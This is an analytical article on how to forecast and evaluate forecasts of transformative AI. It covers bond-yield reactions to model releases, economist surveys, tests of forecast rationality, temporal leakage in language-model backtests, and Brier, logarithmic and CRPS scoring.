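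*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raises another objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if AI creates many new kinds of goods, an extra dollar could stay valuable to people even when they are much richer, so they would have less reason to borrow against future income.

### Bond yields around model releases

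The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at how bond yields changed when news about AI arrived. The July 2026 version uses 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released major models. It tracks the yields of ordinary US Treasury bonds and of TIPS, Treasury bonds that protect against inflation.

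Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because some outsiders had early access. METR, for instance, received GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

To separate good news about AI progress from bad, Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether the median date for general AI on Metaculus moved earlier or later around each release. Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts. The median date moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13.

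To see whether chance could explain the results, they drew 5,000 sets of random trading dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and repeated the calculation for each set. Their second test shifted the whole history of yields by up to 199 trading days relative to the releases. That test allows for one laboratory's release prompting another's, but it needs so much later data that they had to drop releases after 7 July 2025. The p-values below show how often changes at least this large would occur by chance, corrected for the fact that they tested many bonds at once:

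| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Metaculus date moved earlier | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Metaculus date moved earlier | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Metaculus date moved later | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Metaculus date moved later | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

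The evidence is fairly good for releases that brought good news about AI progress but much weaker for the longer window, where overlap is a serious problem. Thirty separate windows of 61 trading days would cover 1,830 trading days, more than twice as many as the sample contains. Andrews and Farboodi estimate the effects of overlapping releases together, which helps only if different releases affect yields in much the same way.

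The fall around the good-news releases remained when any three dates were dropped, though it was not always statistically significant. For longer maturities, it also remained after controlling for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. But neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares reacted clearly, which is odd if these releases changed what investors believed about AI.

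### Why good news might lower yields

The simple theory predicts that faster growth raises interest rates, so a fall after good news about AI contradicts it. In the first version of *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors must have lowered their expectations of growth, their fear of an existential disaster, or both.

This is hard to believe because the implied changes in expectations are so large. With γ at 2, the average release would have to reduce expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points, most of the roughly 2% growth that official forecasters expect. Alternatively, each release would have to lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or 2.93 points in total. Investors could have lowered their estimate that much only if it had been very high to begin with.

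Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) makes a similar point about the yields themselves. The first estimates imply that releases in 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points, when the average yield was about 4.25%. Björkegren also found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models and fell around the others. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the investment firm PIMCO, counted only release days and found that yields fell by about one percentage point in total on those days, even though they rose by about one point over the whole period.

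A change in the chance of extinction can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary Treasuries and TIPS would both be worthless after extinction, so a lower chance of it should raise their prices in the same proportion. But Treasuries rose in price relative to TIPS at maturities of nine years or more, perhaps because investors also expected lower inflation.

Economists have since proposed ways for yields to fall while expected growth rises. One is that the people who set bond prices may not be the people who gain from AI, as in Maresca's model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero and the extra return on shares grows from 6% to over 20%. In Maresca's earlier model (2025), households compete for wealth before AI arrives, and interest rates rise. The predictions differ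 because the two models use different assumptions about who holds which assets and why.

Another possibility is that AI makes wealthy people richer and they save most of the gain, which pushes rates down. Kung, Lustig and Paron's *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) considers a third possibility, that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this in the cost of insuring against a US default, which hardly changed around the releases.

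Investment pushes interest rates in the opposite direction. The Reuters column describes a growing view that AI capex will raise rates by increasing the demand for savings. If these effects partly cancel, a forecaster can't infer the size of any one of them from the yield alone.

A long-term yield, like a forward price for compute, includes a risk premium, which is added to expected short-term rates. AI news can change both the premium and the expected rates, and limits on trading can keep some people's beliefs from affecting either. The bond study gives reasonable evidence that investors react to AI releases, but it doesn't establish what they expect AI to do to the economy. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates, on a podcast described in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age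 of Transformative AI* (2026).

### What economists expect

Asking people directly avoids some of these problems. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants took about eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the experts contacted finished the survey, so the researchers weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of all the economists they had invited.

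Participants forecast the US economy, first taking everything into account and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives median forecasts of yearly GDP growth, averaged over the five years before each date:

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid progress |
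|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average and the moderate one 47%. Even with rapid progress, they forecast slower growth for 2050 than the US average of 4.06% between 1951 and 1973. Their most common reason was slow adoption, and they pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They expected larger changes in work, with the share of adults working or looking for work falling from about 62% to 55% by 2050 in the rapid scenario and to 58.3% in their overall forecast.

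Karger and colleagues then asked whether economists disagree mainly about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI will do to the economy. For GDP growth in 2030, 78.7% of the total variation came from economists' own uncertainty within a scenario. Disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement connected with the scenarios' probabilities for only 0.3%. This contradicts the economist Cunningham (2025), who argued that people disagree mostly about how capable AI will become.

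The survey's other figures help explain why the last share is so small. The middle half of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of between 6.7% and 20%, a gap of about 13 percentage points. They thought rapid progress would add about one percentage point to growth, so that gap changes a growth forecast by about 0.13 points. The middle half of their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a gap of 1.6 points.

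That result depends on who answered. If the economists had all expected advanced AI to bring growth of 30% a year in the rapid scenario, a rate discussed in some of the literature, the same 13-point gap would have moved their forecasts almost four points apart, and their dispute would have been largely about capabilities. The scenarios are also open to interpretation. Two economists who both assume rapid progress may imagine quite different robots, and this difference would be counted as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because the written explanations described fairly similar kinds of AI.

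The forecasts suggest a third explanation for low interest rates, besides the two that Chow and colleagues offered. An investor who gives rapid progress a 14% chance, and thinks it would add one percentage point to growth, would raise their forecast of average growth by 0.14 points. With γ at 1, the real interest rate would rise by about the same amount, which is too small to detect among other movements in bond yields. Investors could therefore expect very capable AI quite soon and still accept a low rate, if they shared the economists' view of its effects.

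That view is harder to reconcile with the largest capex forecasts. US GDP is about $30 trillion, and five years of 2.5% growth would add about $3.9 trillion. The $2 trillion a year that AI owners might need by the early 2030s is about half of that. Some of the money would come from other countries, and some would replace wages or other spending rather than add to GDP, so the two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other. But Andrews and Farboodi cite a model by Wachter and Wachter (2026) in which big technology companies' AI spending, together with industry forecasts, implies expectations of high though very uncertain growth. If that is right, these companies expect considerably more from AI than the median economist does.

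## Testing forecasts before the data are complete

It will take years to find out whether the technology companies or the economists are right about AI and growth, and by then the companies will have spent most of the money. But a forecast can fail a test long before its date arrives, and some tests need no outcome at all. The choice of test depends on what is missing:

| What is missing | Example | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
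|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome still in the future | General AI by 2050 | Compare how well rival forecasts fit events so far | Evidence builds up slowly |
| A score above the test's ceiling | METR time horizons over 16 hours | Record only "above the ceiling" | Forecasts of 20 and 200 hours look equally good |
| A baseline that changes later | AI companies' revenue in 2024 | Keep the old data, and score growth as well as level | The two scores can disagree |
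| A measure that its maker withdraws or replaces | METR's old set of tasks | Run some models on both the old and the new version | The link is only as good as the overlap |
| Results that companies keep private | The size of the largest training run | Score against a range of plausible values | Often no verdict |

When measurements have a ceiling, scoring can favour extreme forecasts. Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon at the end of 2026, and wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her 80th percentile was too long for METR to measure accurately. Her percentiles imply roughly a 77% chance of more than 16 hours, if her uncertainty is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. A rival who expected 100 hours would have given that outcome almost 100%. If METR could report only "above 16 hours", the rival would get the better score, even if the true value were 17 hours.

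A revised baseline can change how large a forecast's error looks. In December 2024, Cotra forecast that the leading AI companies' combined revenue run rate would reach about $17 billion a year later. Sage, which ran the survey, had given a baseline of about $4.5 billion, so Cotra's forecast implied 3.8-fold growth. The run rate reached $30.5 billion, 6.8 times that baseline. But a friend of hers who looked into it thought the 2024 figure was nearer $6.4 billion. If so, the run rate grew 4.8-fold, and her multiple would have given a forecast of about $24 billion. The published $17 billion was still too low, but Cotra thinks she got it by multiplying the baseline, so much of the error may have come from Sage's figure.

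Forecasts are hardest to test when the results are private. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's best guess is that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The project calls its uncertainty about this extremely wide, so it can't confidently say that a forecast of a larger run was wrong.

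### When the event has not happened

Suppose forecaster A gave a 40% chance that some event would have happened by now, and B gave 5%. It hasn't happened. A had put the chance of that at 60% and B at 95%, so

new odds (B against A) = old odds × 0.95/0.60 = old odds × 1.58

Suppose forecaster A gave an event a 40% chance of happening within a period, B gave it 5%, and it didn't happen. Someone who had trusted them equally should now trust B a little more, by 61 to 39. If the event had happened, the evidence would have favoured A by 8 to 1. If both forecasters give the same chances for each later period of equal length, the evidence will favour B by about ten to one only after five periods in total without the event. People who expected something dramatic by 2026 have therefore lost less credibility than their critics might think, unless they were nearly certain.

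The test also requires knowing that the event hasn't happened. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus listed a middle range for the arrival of the first "weakly general" AI, a single system able to do a set list of tasks. The range began on 23 September 2026. If it covers the middle half of the forecast, as on an older copy of the page, forecasters were still giving a 25% chance to dates more than a month in the past. Some may not have updated their answers, but such a forecast can also make sense under the rules in Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*. The official date is when the system was first publicly described, even if people only agree later that it qualifies, and a vote by the question's author and two AI experts settles any dispute. A critic who concluded in October that the event hadn't happened might therefore have to retract that later.

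### When a record refutes a forecast early

If a measure can only go up, a forecast of it can prove too low before the forecast date. The record 80% time horizon is one such measure, because a record doesn't fall when a worse model comes out. The LEAP panel forecast what it would be at the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3.0 for the public. METR put Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, so the public's median was already too low almost eight months before the end of the year.

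The record was still 18 minutes below the experts' median. At METR's slowest doubling time, 196.5 days, it would grow that much in 26 days and reach about 7 hours, twice the experts' median, by 31 December. This projection is much weaker evidence than the measurement, because Mythos may have been unusually good for its date and records move in jumps when companies release models.

A record set before the deadline can refute a forecast only if the forecast was too low. According to the AI Futures Project, a central path at the speed of *AI 2027* would bring the 80% horizon to about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The record was 3.1 hours on 8 May, so it would have to double every 45 days to reach that level, about twice as fast as in METR's steepest trend. Growth that fast is very unlikely, but the forecast can't be strictly refuted before the end of 2026.

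A change in measurement method can lower a record after it is set. METR's software correction in March cut some results by as much as 20%. A cut that size would lower the Mythos result to about 2.5 hours, which would no longer rule out the public's median forecast. A question about a record should therefore specify the version of the measure and whether later corrections count.

Revenue forecasts are harder to refute early. Cotra's median forecast for the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 is $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. Current revenue figures are unconfirmed, so outsiders can't be sure whether the total has already passed $110 billion. Even if it has, her median could still turn out too high, because the question is about December alone and run rates can fall. For example, a combined run rate of $130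 billion in September would drop to $108 billion by December if it fell 6% a month. Asking about the highest run rate of the year would avoid this problem, but companies could then influence the result by choosing which good month to announce.

### How fast reality is moving against a scenario

*AI 2027* made many predictions for the same few years, so its creators could ask how fast the world was moving along the path they had described. They express the answer as a pace, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. For a measure that the scenario expects to rise steadily,

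pace = actual gain / predicted gain over the same period

The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%. Dividing the actual gain of 2.5 points by the predicted gain of 13 gives a simple estimate that progress was 19% as fast as predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

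Overall, the AI Futures Project put the pace at about 65%. It combined the predictions within each category, then combined the categories. The 15 predictions taken individually have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of them concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule, so counting each prediction separately gives computing power more weight. To take an invented example, if those seven all had a pace of 100% and the other eight averaged 55%, the mean of all 15 would be 76%. If the other eight formed four categories, each also averaging 55%, the mean across the five categories would be 64%. The project prefers the lower figure because it thinks most of the uncertainty is about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power. That is a sensible reason, but other forecasters might weight the categories differently.

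The choice matters for the dates. *AI 2027* depicts a "takeoff" from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which began 21 months after the scenario came out in April 2025 in that timeline and ended after 33. Dividing both numbers by the pace gives:

| Average | Pace | Start of takeoff | End of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across categories | 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Mean of single predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
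| Median of single predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The project expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved the date in the first row to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The pace that graders calculate also depends on which forecast path they compare with reality. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the speed of a central path from the project's April 2025 model, but at only 66% of the speed of the curve the project originally published, which contained an error. Critics of *AI 2027* can fairly use the 66% figure, since the published curve was the public forecast, but the 104% figure is more relevant to the quality of the underlying model.

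Changes to the baseline also distorted the score for *uplift*, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. A METR study published after the scenario led the AI Futures Project to lower its estimate of uplift in early 2025, and its estimate for late 2025 is now about what it had originally believed for early 2025. Suppose the project first thought that AI made research 1.3 times as fast and expected 1.5 by the end of the year, but now thinks the true figures were 1.1 and 1.3 (invented numbers). Uplift rose by the predicted 0.2, but a grader who starts from the old 1.3 finds no progress. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was the main reason the uplift score was only 17%. The grader added that the 80% score for revenue and valuation was an average of the two, which hid that revenue was ahead and valuation behind.

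*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, concluded that progress was only about a month behind the scenario. A one-month delay over the first six months means progress at about 83% of the scenario's pace. The AI Futures Project also judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on schedule. But predictions such as AI agents being "impressive in theory" and unreliable in practice leave a lot of room for judgment, especially when forecasters grade their own predictions.

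### Revisions should be unpredictable

If you already know that you'll raise your forecast next month, you should raise it today. A rational forecaster's next revision therefore can't be predictable from earlier ones. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this into a test that works before anyone knows the outcome. Take successive forecasts of the same event and fit

revision = a + λ × previous revision

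λ is zero for a forecaster who uses all the information in past forecasts. If it's positive, one upward revision tends to be followed by another, so forecasters are reacting too slowly. If it's negative, they tend to overshoot and then reverse. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices and found a positive correlation in 50 of them. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, suggested that forecasters may avoid large, sudden revisions because they dislike looking inconsistent.

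A group can fail the test even if none of its members is stubborn. Under sticky information, if a quarter of forecasters update in each period, each of the group's revisions after a piece of news is three-quarters the size of the one before, so λ is 0.75.

Forecast arrival dates for general AI have mostly moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues consider this shift a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it, but all three methods are influenced by much the same news. Nordhaus's argument suggests that if revisions keep going in the same direction, forecasters may have updated too slowly each time. A run of real surprises would produce the same pattern.

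The Metaculus dates for weakly general AI show how hard the test is to apply. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, an undated article, reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than in early 2020. Three saved copies of the forecast, including an undated one of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, give these later values:

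| Copy | Forecasters | Median | Middle range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | 1,523 | October 2027 | December 2025 – March 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | About 1,700 | June 2028 | November 2026 – March 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | About 1,800 | September 2027 | September 2026 – November 2029 |

The median moved eight months later and then almost ten months earlier. These opposite revisions could reflect overreaction or, just as easily, responses to two unrelated pieces of news. New forecasters also joined between the copies, which may have moved the median.

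A median date is the wrong quantity to test anyway. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 5% chance of happening in each coming month, their median is always about 13.5 months away, so it moves a month later with every month that passes. Anyone could predict these revisions, yet the forecaster has made no mistake, because the date will jump back to the present when the event happens, and observers see only the drift until then.

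The probability of the event by a fixed date doesn't have this problem. Interpolating between the points Metaculus published in June gives about a 38% chance by 3 September 2027, and the October copy gives 50%. That is only one revision, and *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) suggests pooling revisions across events when each has only a few forecasts. Pooling would help less than usual with AI, because one important model release can move dozens of forecasts together.

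### Changing your mind should make you more certain

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed a second test that doesn't need the outcome. For a probability p, they define

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

movement = sum of the squared changes in p

For a rational forecaster, expected movement (the sum of squared changes in probability) equals the expected fall in uncertainty (the probability times one minus the probability). For example, a person might watch two coin tosses to see whether both are heads. The initial probability is 25%, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a movement of 5/16 either way. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. The average of the two cases is 3/16, which equals the fall in uncertainty,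 since none remains after the tosses.

A forecaster who keeps swinging between 30% and 70% changes their mind a lot without learning much. Each swing adds 0.16 to movement. Augenblick and Rabin show that for a question starting at 50%, a rational forecaster's total movement has less than a 5% chance of exceeding 2.69, so 17 such swings are enough to reject rationality at the 5% level.

They applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, these people's forecasts moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. Prices for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair passed the test after the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

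Overreacting to weak evidence and underreacting to strong evidence could explain how forecasts can move too much even though Nordhaus found that forecasters move too slowly. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports this pattern in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they will pay too much attention to each week's benchmark scores and too little to a real change in the trend.

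A series of expected dates or prices can't fail this test unless the forecaster also reports their uncertainty. Whether a three-year swing is large depends on whether the forecaster was sure to within a year or had a range of three decades. A forecaster who knows nothing can also pass the test by answering 50% every day until the question resolves.

### Related forecasts should fit together

Some inconsistencies are visible as soon as a forecast comes out. Cotra described her $110 billion forecast as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the $30.5 billion baseline she gave. A fivefold increase would be about $153 billion. Either the dollar figure or the multiple must be a mistake, and the difference is large enough to affect her forecast's score.

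The LEAP panel's forecasts for METR's 80% horizon are also hard to reconcile. The experts expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December 2026, doubling about every seven months. But their median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Growing from 3.4 to eight hours by mid-2030 would require a doubling only every 34 months. The experts may have expected such a sharp slowdown, but it seems more likely that many answered the two questions without comparing them. Superforecasters gave 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown.

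In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, their median date for weakly general AI, that gives January 2030, ten months before their median date for the first fully general AI. The older, undated copy of the forecasts has the same problem, with a gap of 15 months. A reader who wants to use all three numbers has to decide which one to distrust, though the mismatch doesn't prove that the forecasts contradict each other. Only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, medians don't add up exactly, and the definition of general AI may include abilities, such as controlling robots, that a superintelligent program could lack.

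Forecasts can also look inconsistent when they aren't. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but the two predictions don't have to go together. Someone could expect excellent scores and still think human-level AI is far off because they don't believe benchmarks measure the abilities that matter.

### Backtests with the data as they stood

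A backtest applies a forecasting method to past data and compares its forecasts with what followed. To test a trend line, for example, a researcher fits it to data up to January 2024, forecasts January 2025, then moves both dates forward and repeats. This produces many results quickly, but they are a fair test only if the method uses nothing that was unavailable at the date of each forecast.

Revised data can introduce later information into a test of past forecasts. When METR changed its tasks, the annual growth implied by its trend since 2023 rose from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. A researcher who used today's figures to test what a forecaster could have predicted in 2025 would be using a steeper trend than anyone could see at the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar problem in finance. The energy company Enron drastically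 revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original numbers.

The choice of what to test can also reveal the future. Paleka and colleagues point out that after a company closes, journalists write less about it, so questions generated from later news will rarely be about its revenue. The same could easily happen with AI benchmarks. Researchers remember the benchmarks that turned out to be useful, and a trend method that works well on those might have failed on the ones they abandoned.

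### How answers leak into a backtest

Leakage is a particular problem with language models because their training data may include the outcome. Paleka and colleagues also describe several subtler forms of leakage. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. Given that it is now 2025 and the question has already resolved, a model can infer that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. In one published set of questions, at least 3.8% had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason. Using only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the test date avoids this problem but leaves fewer questions.

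Search engines can also reveal later events, even when results are restricted by date. A search for the Japanese peace group Nihon Hidankyo, restricted to January to September 2024, returned a page with a January date that mentioned the group's Nobel Prize, announced in October. The choice of results can give hints even when the pages are correctly dated. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 returned prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Researchers can avoid this by using older or simpler search software, but the model then gets worse information than a real forecaster would have had.

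A model's stated *training cutoff*, the date at which its training data supposedly end, doesn't guarantee that the data contain nothing later. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023. When researchers told it that the cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a Biden–Xi meeting that month. It may have guessed, since press reports in October had already discussed a visit. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only events from at least a few months after the cutoff, or only events after the model's release.

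These problems can reverse a result. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions in which a language model seemed to beat the human crowd, with an average squared error of 0.0934 against 0.0952. The researchers corrected the model's forecasts for over- or underconfidence, but not the crowd's. Without that correction, the model's error was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's. An informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed, and misdated search results and confusion over cutoffs may have helped the model in the original backtest.

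Leaked information doesn't have to be complete to do damage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model it as a pull towards the right answer:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Suppose a model would forecast 40% without leaked information for an event that happened, giving a squared error of 0.36. If the leaked outcome gets half the weight (w = 0.5), the forecast rises to 70% and the squared error falls to 0.09, a reduction of three-quarters. Leakage reduces the error most for surprising events, which a backtest most needs to include.

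People who prepare the evidence for a forecasting test can leak answers without noticing. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven models increasingly detailed briefings on 40 questions. When the AI that wrote the briefings knew the outcome, the models' average probability for the correct answer rose from 52% to 69%. When a second AI wrote them without knowing the outcome, the probability rose only to 57%. The first AI had instructions not to reveal the outcome, and a check found explicit leaks in only 1.67% of cases. The difference may have arisen because the first AI chose evidence that pointed to the correct answer, or because the second AI wrote weaker briefings. A person who reconstructs what forecasters "could have known" in 2022 also risks favoring evidence that points to the known outcome.

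The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this doesn't work, because even without leakage, a model's training data are more informative about the period near its cutoff than about later months. They scored five leading models only on events after the models' cutoffs, where no outcome could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, so the usual check would have wrongly flagged them for leakage.

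Measuring leakage requires something to compare the model with. One method looks for a sudden drop in accuracy at the training cutoff, since accuracy should decline only gradually if the model hasn't memorised the answers. Another checks whether the model's scores change over time in the same way as those of a similar model whose training ended before the events in question. Zhang and Stadie planted leaks in test models and found that these methods detected them. Among leading commercial models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. Five other models looked suspicious on the usual check but showed no significant leakage with these methods, which can miss small amounts.

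## Measuring forecast errors

After an outcome is known, someone still has to choose how to measure a forecast's error, and that choice can change how accurate the forecast looks. The 2025 AI Digest survey, which 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, provides an example. On one set of questions, the median forecasts did either slightly worse than coin tosses or much better, depending on how the graders treated one doubtful result.

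### Scores for probabilities

The *Brier score* is the squared error of a probability p:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score* depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Lower is better for both. If the event happens, the penalties are:

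| Stated probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |

Both scores are proper, so honesty pays. Someone who thinks an event 60% likely, but states p, has an expected Brier score of

0.6 × (1 − p)² + 0.4 × p² = (p − 0.6)² + 0.24

which is lowest when p is 60%. Suppose the penalty were instead the plain difference between p and the outcome. Saying 60% would then cost 0.48 on average and saying 100% only 0.40, so the forecaster would do best to exaggerate. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, notes that people still commonly use linear scores of this kind.

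Two proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose two events both happen, and forecaster A gave them probabilities of 5% and 95%, while forecaster B gave both 30%. A has the better average Brier score (0.45 against 0.49), but B has the better average logarithmic score (1.20 against 1.52). Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that the rankings can differ even with unlimited data, unless one of the forecasters is perfect. They also note that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

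The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters a great deal for small risks. If the true chance of a disaster is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% has an expected Brier score less than 1% worse than one who says 1%, but an expected logarithmic score 25% worse. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) repeats an old objection to the logarithmic score, which is that it has no upper limit. A single forecast of 0% can therefore ruin an otherwise excellent record if the event happens.

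### Scores for quantities

Forecasters of a rent or a revenue figure often give quantiles. *Quantile loss* is proportional to the size of the miss, but at a different rate on each side. If the forecaster expects the outcome to fall below some value with probability τ,

loss = τ × (outcome − forecast) if the outcome is higher

loss = (1 − τ) × (forecast − outcome) if the outcome is lower

Suppose a company forecasts $4.10 as the 90th percentile of next year's H100 rent. If the rent turns out to be $4.60, the loss is 0.9 × $0.50 = $0.45. If it is $3.60, the loss is 0.1 × $0.50 = $0.05. Because an error counts nine times as much when the rent is above the forecast, the company minimizes its expected loss by choosing a value that it thinks the rent has a 10% chance of exceeding. For a median forecast, errors in both directions are multiplied by 0.5, so the loss is half the absolute error.

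The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) covers a whole distribution. It is the Brier score for "the outcome is at or below x", added up over every possible x:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{outcome ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below x, and the second term is 1 if the outcome was at or below x and 0 otherwise. For a point forecast, the CRPS is simply the absolute error, which makes it easy to compare point forecasts with distributions. Take a rent that turns out to be $3.00:

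| Forecast | CRPS |
|---|---|
| $2.50 for certain | $0.50 |
| Equal chances of $2.00 and $3.00 | $0.25 |
| Equal chances of $1.00 and $5.00 | $1.00 |

The last forecast has exactly the right average but scores worst because it is too wide. A forecaster gets a good CRPS by being close and confident, and gets credit for a near miss. The logarithmic score for a quantity uses only the probability density at the exact outcome, so a near miss earns no credit.

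### Better than what?

Scores mean little without a comparison. *Skill* measures improvement over a naive baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score / baseline's average score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 100%, one who matches the baseline has 0%, and one who does worse has negative skill. The baseline could be a constant 50%, the past frequency of the event, the latest value or a simple trend.

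*Forecasting* warns that skill is not a proper score. The problem is worst when graders average skill scores calculated separately for each question. Suppose the baseline forecast is 10%, so its Brier score is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 50% would get the best expected skill by saying about 1%, because their own Brier score is divided by only 0.01 if the event doesn't happen. Averaging the forecaster's and the baseline's Brier scores over many questions before dividing removes most of this incentive.

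### Three risk levels at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2023 safety framework rated its models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in several areas. The survey asked how likely each rating was to rise by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that three did:

| Risk area | Median forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | 0.1600 | 0.511 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | 0.4900 | 1.204 |
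| Model autonomy | 65% | 0.1225 | 0.431 |
| **Average** | | **0.2575** | **0.715** |
| Always saying 50% | | 0.2500 | 0.693 |

By either score, the median forecasts have a skill of −3%. Epoch describes them more favorably, saying that the median forecaster correctly expected two of the three rises. That amounts to counting forecasts on the right side of 50%. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, such a count treats all forecasts on the same side alike, so 51% and 99% would get equal credit.

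Three questions are far too few to show that these forecasters were no better than a coin flip. If their probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, all three would happen 12% of the time. But the events were linked, because general progress in AI raises every rating and the same company assigns them all. If they were as closely linked as the probabilities allow, all three would happen whenever the least likely one did, which is 30% of the time. The score also depends heavily on that least likely event, a rise in the chemical and biological rating. If that rating hadn't risen, the average would have been 0.124, about half the coin flip's score.

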